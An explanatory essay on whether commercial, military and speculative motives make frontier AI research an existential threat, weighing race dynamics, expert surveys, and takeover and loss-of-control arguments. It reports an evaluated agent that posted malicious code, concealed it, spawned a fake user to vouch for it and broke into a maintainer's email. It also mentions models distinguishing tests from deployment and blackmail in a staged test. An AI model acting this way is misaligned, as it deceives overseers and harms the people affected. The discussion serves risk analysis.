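# Does AI research driven by profit, military power and speculation threaten human survival, and what does laboratory secrecy do to the answer?

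## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A few companies, the main frontier laboratories, now do most of the research that makes artificial intelligence more capable. A frontier laboratory is any company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time. These companies get their money from customers, governments and their armed forces, and investors who expect the largest returns from systems that nobody has built yet. Since the early 1950s, scientists have warned that machines more capable than people might take control of the future or end human life. Some critics now make a more specific charge about why people build such machines.

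The charge is that AI research is more likely to end in existential catastrophe because profit, military power and speculation drive it. This is the motive claim. Its main rival is the technology claim, that highly capable AI is about equally dangerous no matter who builds it or why.

The motive claim, as people usually make it, contains four assertions, and each needs its own evidence:

- Advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
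- The present drives raise the probability of one.
- They raise it by a lot.
- People outside the laboratories can tell by how much.

A person may hold the technology claim while accepting only that AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone else may think the drives matter a great deal but deny that any published evidence shows how much. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step on a path to disaster does not automatically support the whole path. For example, proof that a company skipped a safety test would help show whether commercial pressure makes developers careless, but not whether careless development can kill everyone.

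### Existential catastrophe and the routes to it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a lasting loss of control to AI systems. This definition is based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent destruction of most of its potential. The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

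Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a disaster "catastrophic" when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and "existential" only when humanity could never recover its full potential. An existential catastrophe need not involve mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way of regaining it.

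*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. It can happen when training gives a model goals that its developers did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also describes a passive form, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they trust the systems' judgment. This form can occur without any AI system resisting people, but it becomes an existential threat only if people can no longer take the decisions back.

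In *deliberate misuse*, the AI system works as designed, and a person uses it to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Grey and Segerie worry that AI removes bottlenecks, so that one determined person could do what once took a team of experts and a large budget.

*War* is another route, since AI could make wars more likely or worse. *AI Race*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, gives two mechanisms. Leaders who risk no soldiers' lives face less scrutiny when they order an attack, and systems set to retaliate automatically could turn an accident into a full war. But Bostrom thinks survivors might well rebuild civilization after a complete collapse, so anyone who relies on this route has to explain why survivors of even a global nuclear war would fail to rebuild.

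### The drives

Profit is the simplest of the drives. A company earns money by selling access to its models and loses customers when a rival's models are better. The military drive comes from governments and armed forces wanting more capable systems than their adversaries have. Some public assessments leave this drive out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities in several countries, covers only non-military settings, though it acknowledges that military uses are an important part of the subject. Either drive can produce a race, a contest in which each competitor gains from speed because being first brings a large prize.

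"Speculation" has two senses here. Speculative investment is money spent on AI in expectation of returns from systems that do not yet exist. Research is speculative when nobody can predict the properties of the system it will produce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes both. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, betting that computing power will continue to matter. Training is so complex that developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave.

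The two senses often go together, because investors are paying for a system that can do what present ones cannot, and new abilities are the hardest to foresee. But a university group with no investors could train a system it does not understand, and a company could borrow recklessly to run models it understands well. The financial bet threatens human survival only if it changes what people build, how fast they build it, or what precautions they take.

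A laboratory can use the same model to sell subscriptions to the public, supply an army and attract the investment it depends on. If it brings a release forward by two months, the reason might be a rival's product, a defence contract or the next round of fundraising, and the people who made the decision may not know how much each one mattered. Removing one motive might therefore change little, because a laboratory that gave up military work, for example, would still have to satisfy its investors.

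According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires an AI system that is able to undermine control, tends to do so, and has the opportunity, through access to important infrastructure and permission to act. Capability and tendency seem to depend largely on the technology, although rushed training could affect both. Opportunity depends on people's decisions, so profit, military power and speculation could matter most there. Bengio and colleagues write that economic incentives and strategic pressure shape those decisions, and that firms may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that take money or time.

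### The need for a comparison

The motive claim is that AI research is more dangerous than it would otherwise be, which means little until someone specifies the alternative. There are at least three, and the answer depends on which one is used.

One alternative is pacing, in which the same companies continue but deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Whether pacing helps depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe may occur, given that it has not occurred yet. If the hazard is a constant *h* per year through a dangerous period of *T* years, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−*hT*). An invented hazard of 1% a year for ten years gives a chance of about 9.5%. Halving the hazard while doubling the period leaves that chance unchanged. Going slower therefore reduces the total danger only if the hazard falls by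 a larger factor than the period grows, which is why advocates of pacing put so much weight on what safety researchers would do with the extra time.

A public or international project would remove shareholders, and it would also end the race if every serious competitor joined. Supporters of a purely national project might get neither result, since it could keep and even strengthen the military drive. Who would be in charge also matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* treats control as relative, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. For example, a government could keep firm control of its AI systems while its citizens lost control of the government.

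The remaining alternative is no such research at all. Present research is bound to carry more risk from new AI systems than that alternative, even if everyone running the laboratories had good motives. This comparison alone therefore doesn't support the motive claim, because the same result follows from the technology claim. It also leaves out any help that advanced AI might give against other threats to survival, which is the starting point of one of the founding papers on the subject.

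### How the argument developed

Early warnings about AI had little to do with the motives behind the research. The computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (reprinted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good (1962) described how this could happen. He suggested that the hard part might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. More money would then produce a machine at the level of a baby, and a little more would produce one at the level of the baby Newton, which people could educate and set to designing a better machine.

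The better-known version is by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument does not depend on who pays for the machine. Good favoured building it, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on its early construction.

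Good later changed his mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes finding a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 to accompany an award. Writing in the third person, Good now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in his original opening sentence, and thought that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". Good, who had given the technology claim its best-known mechanism, was making an early statement of something close to the motive claim, but he offered no argument for it.

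Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, added commerce to the argument. In April 2000 he published an essay in *Wired* magazine, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, about the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). Interviewed that month for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he said that among the differences between these technologies and nuclear weapons was that "they are commercial technologies, not military". States had controlled the bomb through the plutonium and uranium plants needed to make it, but the new technologies were in the private sector, outside such control. They promised so much wealth, he said, that it was no surprise the technology-heavy NASDAQ stock market was going crazy.

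However, Joy's remarks only partly support the motive claim. In the same interview he said that he was not worried about the commercial companies, whose conduct would be difficult to manage but not inconceivably so. He feared "crazy people" with powerful computers at home. But that same year he told Casey Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that a megalomaniac troubled him less than "some sort of normal business venture that has an unforeseen outcome". The two remarks may be consistent if he expected accidents from companies and malice from individuals. His fear about home computers only partly fits today's AI. Training a leading model takes industrial-scale data centres, which are closer to the uranium plant, but Joy's worry about individuals applies once a developer lets the public download the model.

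Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy had predicted the future from the technology alone. They recalled that experts in 1974 had predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but costs, protest and regulation had kept the number running to about 100. Forecasters who ignored society had been wrong about the benefits of technology and might also be wrong about its dangers. The record since then is mixed. One of their examples of a technology forever just around the corner was natural language processing, which is now the basis of every chatbot. Institutions can also push a technology forward as well as restrain it, and Brown and Duguid themselves counted military interests and envy between countries among the reasons for adopting nuclear power.

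By 2015, mainstream warnings about AI included both rivalries. When *Science* magazine asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a likely path from AI to disaster, he named "corporations seeking a super-technological advantage" and countries trying to build AI before their enemies (Common Dreams, 2015). He also named gradual dependence on AI, which requires no race. Bostrom's 2012 paper had traced the largest existential risks to future technological breakthroughs, with little emphasis on who achieves them. With Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, he also produced a formal model of an AI race in which teams can sacrifice safety for speed.

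### What a laboratory could disclose

A frontier laboratory has information that would help to settle these disputes, and it could publish much of it. It could report what its models can do, including those it has not released. It could give the results of its safety tests and explain how it ran them, which matters because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It could disclose incidents, both those that did harm and those that staff caught in time, and describe its safeguards and how often they fail. It could also say how much of its research its own models do, with what permissions, and who checks the work. Opacity is the gap between what a laboratory knows about its models and practices and what outsiders can learn. A laboratory can narrow this gap with a risk report, in which a developer states how dangerous it thinks its models are and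 gives its evidence. It may first make redactions, removing information before publication. It can also let in an outside evaluator, an organisation that examines a laboratory's models or practices without belonging to it.

Bostrom recommends treating probability as the degree of belief that a reasonable observer should have given the available evidence, so secrecy affects the probability itself. In his example, a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion is unsafe for someone who cannot tell, even if it is empty. A laboratory and an outsider can therefore reasonably hold different probabilities of catastrophe. Bostrom adds that a risk assessment may itself be wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in ten. The overall risk is then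 about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. An outsider who cannot inspect the calculation has no good way to lower that part of the estimate.

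## The case that AI research as now driven threatens humanity

People who warn about AI research often argue both that companies and governments are rushing towards money and power, and that nobody knows how to control a machine smarter than its makers. The first argument attributes the danger to the motives behind the research, and the second to the technology itself. Either could be true without the other, and each points to a different remedy.

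### The motive claim as an argument

The reasoning behind the motive claim resembles the economics of pollution. A factory owner who installs a filter pays the whole cost, while everyone downwind shares the benefit, so owners install fewer filters than the town would want. AI adds a race:

1. Safety work costs a developer time.
2. The first developer to build a sufficiently capable system takes most of the prize.
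3. If such a system causes a catastrophe, the harm falls on everyone.
4. So each developer, deciding alone, spends less on safety than all of them would choose together.

This argument does not depend on greed. A developer who would gladly spend six more months on testing if its rivals did the same may still refuse to do so alone. As this argument would lead one to expect, Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that some chief executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have supported slowing AI development so that safety measures can catch up.

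Premise 1 is true of some safety work and false of the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came out of research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so companies would pay for it even if they cared nothing for safety. Few customers, however, would notice better protection against theft. Paul Christiano, who helped invent that training method at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He estimated that the security work would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A laboratory that stopped alone might give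 its rivals most of a year to gain on it.

Premise 3 is the most secure, although the comparison with pollution is imperfect. A factory owner can live upwind, but an existential catastrophe would kill or disempower a developer's own staff and investors, so developers have a reason to be careful that polluters lack. A purely self-interested developer would still count only its own share of the loss. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so if an accident bankrupts it, its shareholders lose the same amount whether a thousand people die or a million.

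Premise 2 is the weakest. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, and one that falls a few months behind loses customers but survives. The first to arrive would take most of the prize only if its lead kept growing, for example because its AI systems did the research that produced better ones, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Informed people disagree about how likely that is. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. A winner whose methods are stolen may also not keep the prize for long. But developers will hurry if they believe that the first takes most, so the belief can cause harm even if it is false.

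The conclusion in step 4 also depends on developers being unable to reach an agreement they trust. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, which suggests that he sees persuasion as the main obstacle. More importantly, spending too little on safety raises the danger only if the missing work would have reduced it. The motive claim therefore needs a further premise, usually unstated, that more time and money for safety would make a catastrophe much less likely. Defenders of the technology claim reject that premise.

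### What a panel of experts made of competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey to treat competition as a separate risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

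One item on the list was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 if companies and governments carried on as before, which tied it for first place with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from competition at 16.6%, or 7% with "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell proportionally less, from 21.5% to 12%.

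At face value this supports the motive claim, because the panel judged racing to be very dangerous and thought that ordinary policy could remove more than half the danger. In written comments, experts said that race pressure and the advantage of moving first make the worst risks possible. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the countermeasures vague, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

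The study is much weaker evidence about human survival. Its "catastrophic" level began at a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy and privacy. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting tournaments using a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probability estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

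The sample is also a problem. Only 68 of the 272 experts rated competitive dynamics, all of whom had named it as a subject they knew. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five chosen most often. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

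The ratings are also hard to use for comparing motives with technology. A race harms people mostly by leading someone to release a dangerous system, and dangerous capabilities were a separate item on the list. An expert who feared a hurried release of a powerful model could reasonably have counted the same disaster under both items.

### The technology claim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the most extreme form of the technology claim. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long studied the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They conclude that people lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

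They start with how developers make these systems. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* explain that modern AI is unlike traditional handcrafted software. Engineers choose the training data and a way to score the system's outputs, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. No engineer writes the system's goals, and nobody can yet read them reliably from the numbers.

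Good scores do not show what a system's goals are either. A system that aims to help people and one that aims for high ratings will act alike as long as helping earns high ratings. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet it produced people who use contraception, because they had evolved other desires that used to result in spreading their genes.

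An AI system with slightly wrong goals might still do harm. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy with red cubes until there is too little energy for both projects. Similarly, an AI system with almost any large goal could benefit from energy, computing power and its own continued operation, all of which people might want to take away.

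Yudkowsky and Soares think people would lose such a conflict and get no second attempt. In Toronto in November 2026, at the lecture series named after him, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent system to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

This reasoning does not depend on profit or military rivalry. A university team with a patient donor would use the same training procedure and end up with the same unreadable numbers. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research scientists predict "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. On this view, profit and rivalry mainly make the dangerous system arrive sooner, leaving less time to prevent the catastrophe. Grey and Segerie similarly treat misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goals, as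 a danger that exists whatever the developers intend. They list race pressure and corporate indifference among the "amplifiers" that make every danger worse.

At the Toronto lectures, Christiano gave a recent example that Field also describes. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the code's human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid what it had done and set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

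The case is good evidence that training can produce a system that does things its developers would forbid, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The agent used terrible means to pursue a task people had given it, and it did not get away with it. Other current systems behave well most of the time, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much this tells us about later systems that could overpower people. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a weak system to behave well whatever its goals, so they can discount this evidence. That makes their position hard to test before it is too late, which should somewhat reduce their confidence but is not evidence against the possibility that they are right.

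Reviewers have found other gaps. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The conflict over resources is also open to doubt, because it follows most clearly for a system that wants as much as possible of something. A system with a limited goal or a weak preference might have little use for the rest of the world's energy.

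The main reply is that developers could hand the alignment problem to AI systems of roughly human ability before superhuman AI arrives. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay answering the book, gives the example of running the equivalent of 10,000 of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed. That would supply 100,000 researcher-years of work in one year, far more than the field has done so far. People would only have to align systems about as intelligent as themselves, and those systems would then align their more capable successors.

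The plan's obvious weakness is that it requires trustworthy AI systems. If nobody can read an AI system's goals, nobody can be sure that 10,000 copies of it are trying to solve the problem, and human reviewers could check only a small part of their work. Still, a system of human ability is easier to check than a superhuman one, and people can correct it if it fails. The reply makes the book's near-certainty hard to defend, but it doesn't show that the plan would work. Christiano, who also hopes that AI systems will find the solution, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

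### Would an unhurried public project be safer?

Suppose a public or non-profit project were building the first superhuman AI, with no rivals and no deadline. Anyone who holds the motive claim should expect this project to be much safer than the present companies. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to fail too, perhaps some years later, and this is the main disagreement between the two positions. Most of the expected gain in safety would come from having no need to hurry, since a change of legal form would achieve little by itself. OpenAI, for example, has a non-profit foundation at its head and competes as hard as its rivals.

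Even some pessimists grant that time matters. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* attributes much of the technical and political difficulty of avoiding catastrophe to time pressure. With decades to work with AI capable of advanced science, people could try approaches, fail and try again. But the powerful system would already exist during those decades, and would have to not yet be doing catastrophic harm. A patient project can easily take more years before building such a system, and use them to study weaker systems, whose failures people survive, and raise capability in small steps. Whether this is enough depends on whether dangerous tendencies show up while people can still correct them, or only once a system is strong enough to act on them.

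Hurry also affects the plan to let AI systems do the alignment research. A laboratory with 10,000 artificial researchers could assign them to safety or to building a more capable model, and if a rival were close behind, it would be tempted to choose the model. This plan is the best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, but it works best when laboratories are not in a hurry, and according to the motive claim, they are.

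A patient project would also have to keep its secrets. Christiano fears that if a laboratory slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, treats this as a further concern beyond the usual one about companies racing each other. Good motives inside one project would therefore not protect anyone if less careful people could copy its work.

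Christiano's own estimates fall between the two claims. At the Toronto lectures he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would "call the shots" and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He believes that speed matters a great deal and hopes that governments will slow development down, but he thinks the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even then.

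The next week, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave figures for a shorter period. He put the risk of takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they do not slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply that superintelligence built in a hurry would have a more than 30% chance of taking over. He gave no matching figure for superintelligence built slowly, which is needed to determine his view of the crux. These are one expert's judgments, and he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

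An unhurried project would probably be safer, if only because it could stop when its researchers found something alarming, but it is unclear how much safer. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that misalignment and competitive deployment need not have the same causes or call for the same safeguards, so ending the competition could leave misalignment unsolved.

### Changing the incentives or banning the technology

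Someone who thinks patience would make AI much safer has reason to change the incentives, and each premise of the motive claim suggests a way to do it. If every developer had to do the same safety work, none would fall behind by taking the time to do it. Sharing the gains would make it less important to be first. Liability and compulsory insurance, two of the measures that Saeri and colleagues discuss, would make developers pay for harm that now falls on others. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, however, so liability could reduce that risk only indirectly, by punishing smaller accidents or by making insurers demand precautions in advance.

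If patience would not make AI research much safer, better incentives would not be enough either, and the natural remedy is to prohibit the technology. The best-known proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, launched in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The proposal makes no exception for charities or universities.

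Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon all signed the statement, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, while a list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main site appears to give 134,015. But a signature is poor evidence that someone accepts the technology claim. The introduction to the statement refers to opposition to a "rush" to superintelligence, and a person who worried only about the race could sign because a ban would end it. The demand for public support is separate from safety, since someone could think superintelligence perfectly controllable and still object to a few companies building it without asking the public.

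Public Citizen and three other non-profits also combine the two arguments in a lawsuit they filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. According to Swenson, the plaintiffs warn of a permanent loss of control and cite the companies' own statements that their technology might destroy humanity. They object that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

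The lawsuit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which concerns the conduct of businesses. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include the development of superintelligence and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. But Yudkowsky and Soares would object to both practices no matter who carried them out. When the report appeared, the day after the filing, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

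An order against the five companies would remove some of the leading competitors from the race. That might satisfy supporters of the motive claim if no one replaced them, but supporters of the technology claim would find the order far too narrow, because every developer outside the case could continue its work.

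## Two objections: companies have reasons to be careful, and reasons to exaggerate

Public Citizen and its allies use AI companies' warnings as evidence against the companies. Two common objections, if correct, would make those warnings much less alarming. One is that a company has strong selfish reasons not to cause a catastrophe, so its motives are no great threat. The other is that company leaders talk about catastrophe because it is good for business.

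### How self-interest could protect people

Customers provide the simplest protection because they refuse products that fail them. If an AI agent ignores instructions and deletes a bank's records, the bank will find another supplier. A laboratory that wants the bank's money therefore has to train agents that do what people ask, which is part of alignment.

Accidents are also expensive. They damage a company's reputation, and victims can sue, even over software. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, describes how serious car accidents exposed the social media company Snap to liability for a filter that displayed the user's speed.

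A laboratory's leaders would have a reason to be careful even without customers or lawsuits to worry about, because they would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for relying on ordinary incentives in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and people to remain in control. In remarks that O'Reilly quotes, Narayanan called safety "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and rejected extraordinary steps such as a pause.

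Narayanan and Kapoor do not think markets protect people in every industry. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, gives aviation and self-driving cars as examples where incentives can favour safety, and social media as one where they did not. The difference is whether people can tell which company caused a harm and whether the law makes it pay. Investigators can trace a plane crash to a faulty part, but it is much harder to prove that an app made a particular teenager depressed.

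The record of self-driving cars partly supports them. Uber gave up its programme in 2020, two years after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, while Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, avoided such accidents and kept growing. But Fortune (2024) leaves open whether Waymo owed this to "superior safeguards or mere luck", and with so few companies, luck is hard to rule out. Regulators were also watching, so the record doesn't show the effect of the market alone. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that without regulation and clear standards, these companies would cut corners to reach the market quickly.

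Fear of a bad headline can even make a company too careful. Semafor attributes Google's slow rollout of its self-driving cars to the risk of an accident. It cites a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing such cars as soon as they drive slightly better than people could prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths over three decades. The public blames a company for the people its cars kill, but hardly ever for the people an earlier release would have saved. Concern for reputation therefore leads companies to avoid the harms they would be blamed for, which may not be the largest ones.

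Anthropic's leaders also describe a "race to the top", in which one company publicly adopts a safeguard and, if customers, recruits and legislators like it, rivals copy it so as not to look worse. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. Bengio and colleagues confirm that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but find little evidence on how well these work over time.

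A race to the top works only if outsiders can tell which company is ahead on safety. They can compare published policies but can seldom see whether staff follow them, so a company gains more from announcing a safeguard than from making it work. Outsiders must also be willing to criticise the companies. *What just happened?*, an essay about the AI safety community, faults its members for hardly ever criticising the leading companies until recently, even when those companies misused the community's arguments. If so, companies could earn a reputation for safety too easily.

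### Harms that nobody punishes in time

These commercial pressures work best against harm that is frequent, visible, and traceable to a company. An existential catastrophe has none of these features before it happens. Afterwards, either nobody is left to sue or the survivors have lost the power to hold anyone liable.

Companies can escape punishment even for ordinary harms. Bengio and colleagues report that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In a law review article, Kolt (2024) calls rare and extreme harms from AI "algorithmic black swans" and expects developers to underinvest in preventing them. He contrasts developers with civil engineers, for whom safety is already part of building a bridge.

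The fear of bankruptcy makes this worse, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Suppose a start-up will go bankrupt unless it releases a better model this year, and six more months of testing would make it miss that deadline. If it skips the tests, it will probably survive, with a small chance of a disaster that would also bankrupt it. The owners do better by skipping the tests, however much harm the disaster might do to everyone else.

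This reply is weaker if smaller failures come first. When the agent broke into a software maintainer's email, people could see the failure and trace it to a particular model. Customers, courts and journalists can punish incidents like that, and a company that wants to avoid them may find the underlying fault before it causes a larger failure. But the company may also train the model only until the incidents seem to stop. They would also seem to stop if the model had learned to hide its misbehaviour, and the company would have no commercial reason to look further.

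Narayanan and Kapoor would add that nobody hands important decisions to an untested system. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they describe "extremely strong safety-related speed limits", often backed by regulators, on the use of AI in highly consequential tasks. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals learn from such failures to be slow and suspicious, but the failures also show that customers may discover a fault only after they start using a product.

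A laboratory that uses its own model for research doesn't face those limits. It does not have to persuade a hospital or a medical regulator, and it gains the most from moving quickly. If loss of control begins inside the laboratory, the slow spread of AI through the rest of the economy offers little protection. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar exception for misuse, noting in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology.

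Their answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would pay people to report software flaws, help hospitals and power grids test their defences, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that restricting dangerous models would gain only a few months before rivals and freely downloadable models caught up, and that enforcing the restrictions would require ever more government control over research. This argument is strong for attacks that society can survive and learn from, but weaker for a system that people cannot stop, because recovery requires people who can still repair the damage.

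They also think that AI arms races are specific to particular sectors and that regulators should deal with them sector by sector. But Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told Canadian legislators that liability is a useful tool that does not resolve his main concerns, because the same general-purpose system could help to discover a drug, develop a dangerous biological compound and hack computers (openparliament.ca). A rule for medical AI would cover only the drug discovery.

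### Why fear of death may not slow anyone down

Developers would die in an extinction too, so they have a reason to be careful even if no court or customer would punish them. But each developer controls only its own share of the risk. Suppose five laboratories would each add two percentage points to the chance of human extinction by hurrying. The leaders of each might accept two points for a good chance of winning an enormous prize, but never ten. If all five hurry, nobody gains a lead, and they all face a ten-point risk that none of them would have chosen.

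People who build AI would behave the same way without any such trap if they believed the danger was small. Most of them might think that the benefits, which could include great wealth and much longer lives, justify the risk. They would then have little reason to want a collective slowdown, since they would already be moving at the speed they prefer.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by July 2026, suggests that many insiders would welcome at least the option of a slowdown. The signatories, who include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, write that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Signing required little of them, and they ask for the means to slow down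 without saying that anyone should use them yet. But people who thought their companies' self-interest already produced about the right speed would have little reason to ask for such tools.

Fear could restrain companies more if the danger were large and obvious, and in one formal model, high danger makes competing firms slow down. But a frightened developer can also decide to go faster if it thinks it is more careful than its rivals and wants to build the technology before they do.

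### Three versions of the self-serving warning

Critics who think the warnings are self-serving disagree about what the companies gain from them.

Companies may warn about AI's dangers for publicity, since a warning that a machine could defeat humanity also suggests that it is powerful enough to do useful work. Investors may be a more plausible audience than customers. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the two companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital before selling shares to the public. Researchers do sometimes design a demonstration with an audience in mind. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that a staged test in which AI models resorted to blackmail was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers.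 That is a reason to check how the researchers set up the test, though people who sincerely believed in the danger would also want vivid evidence.

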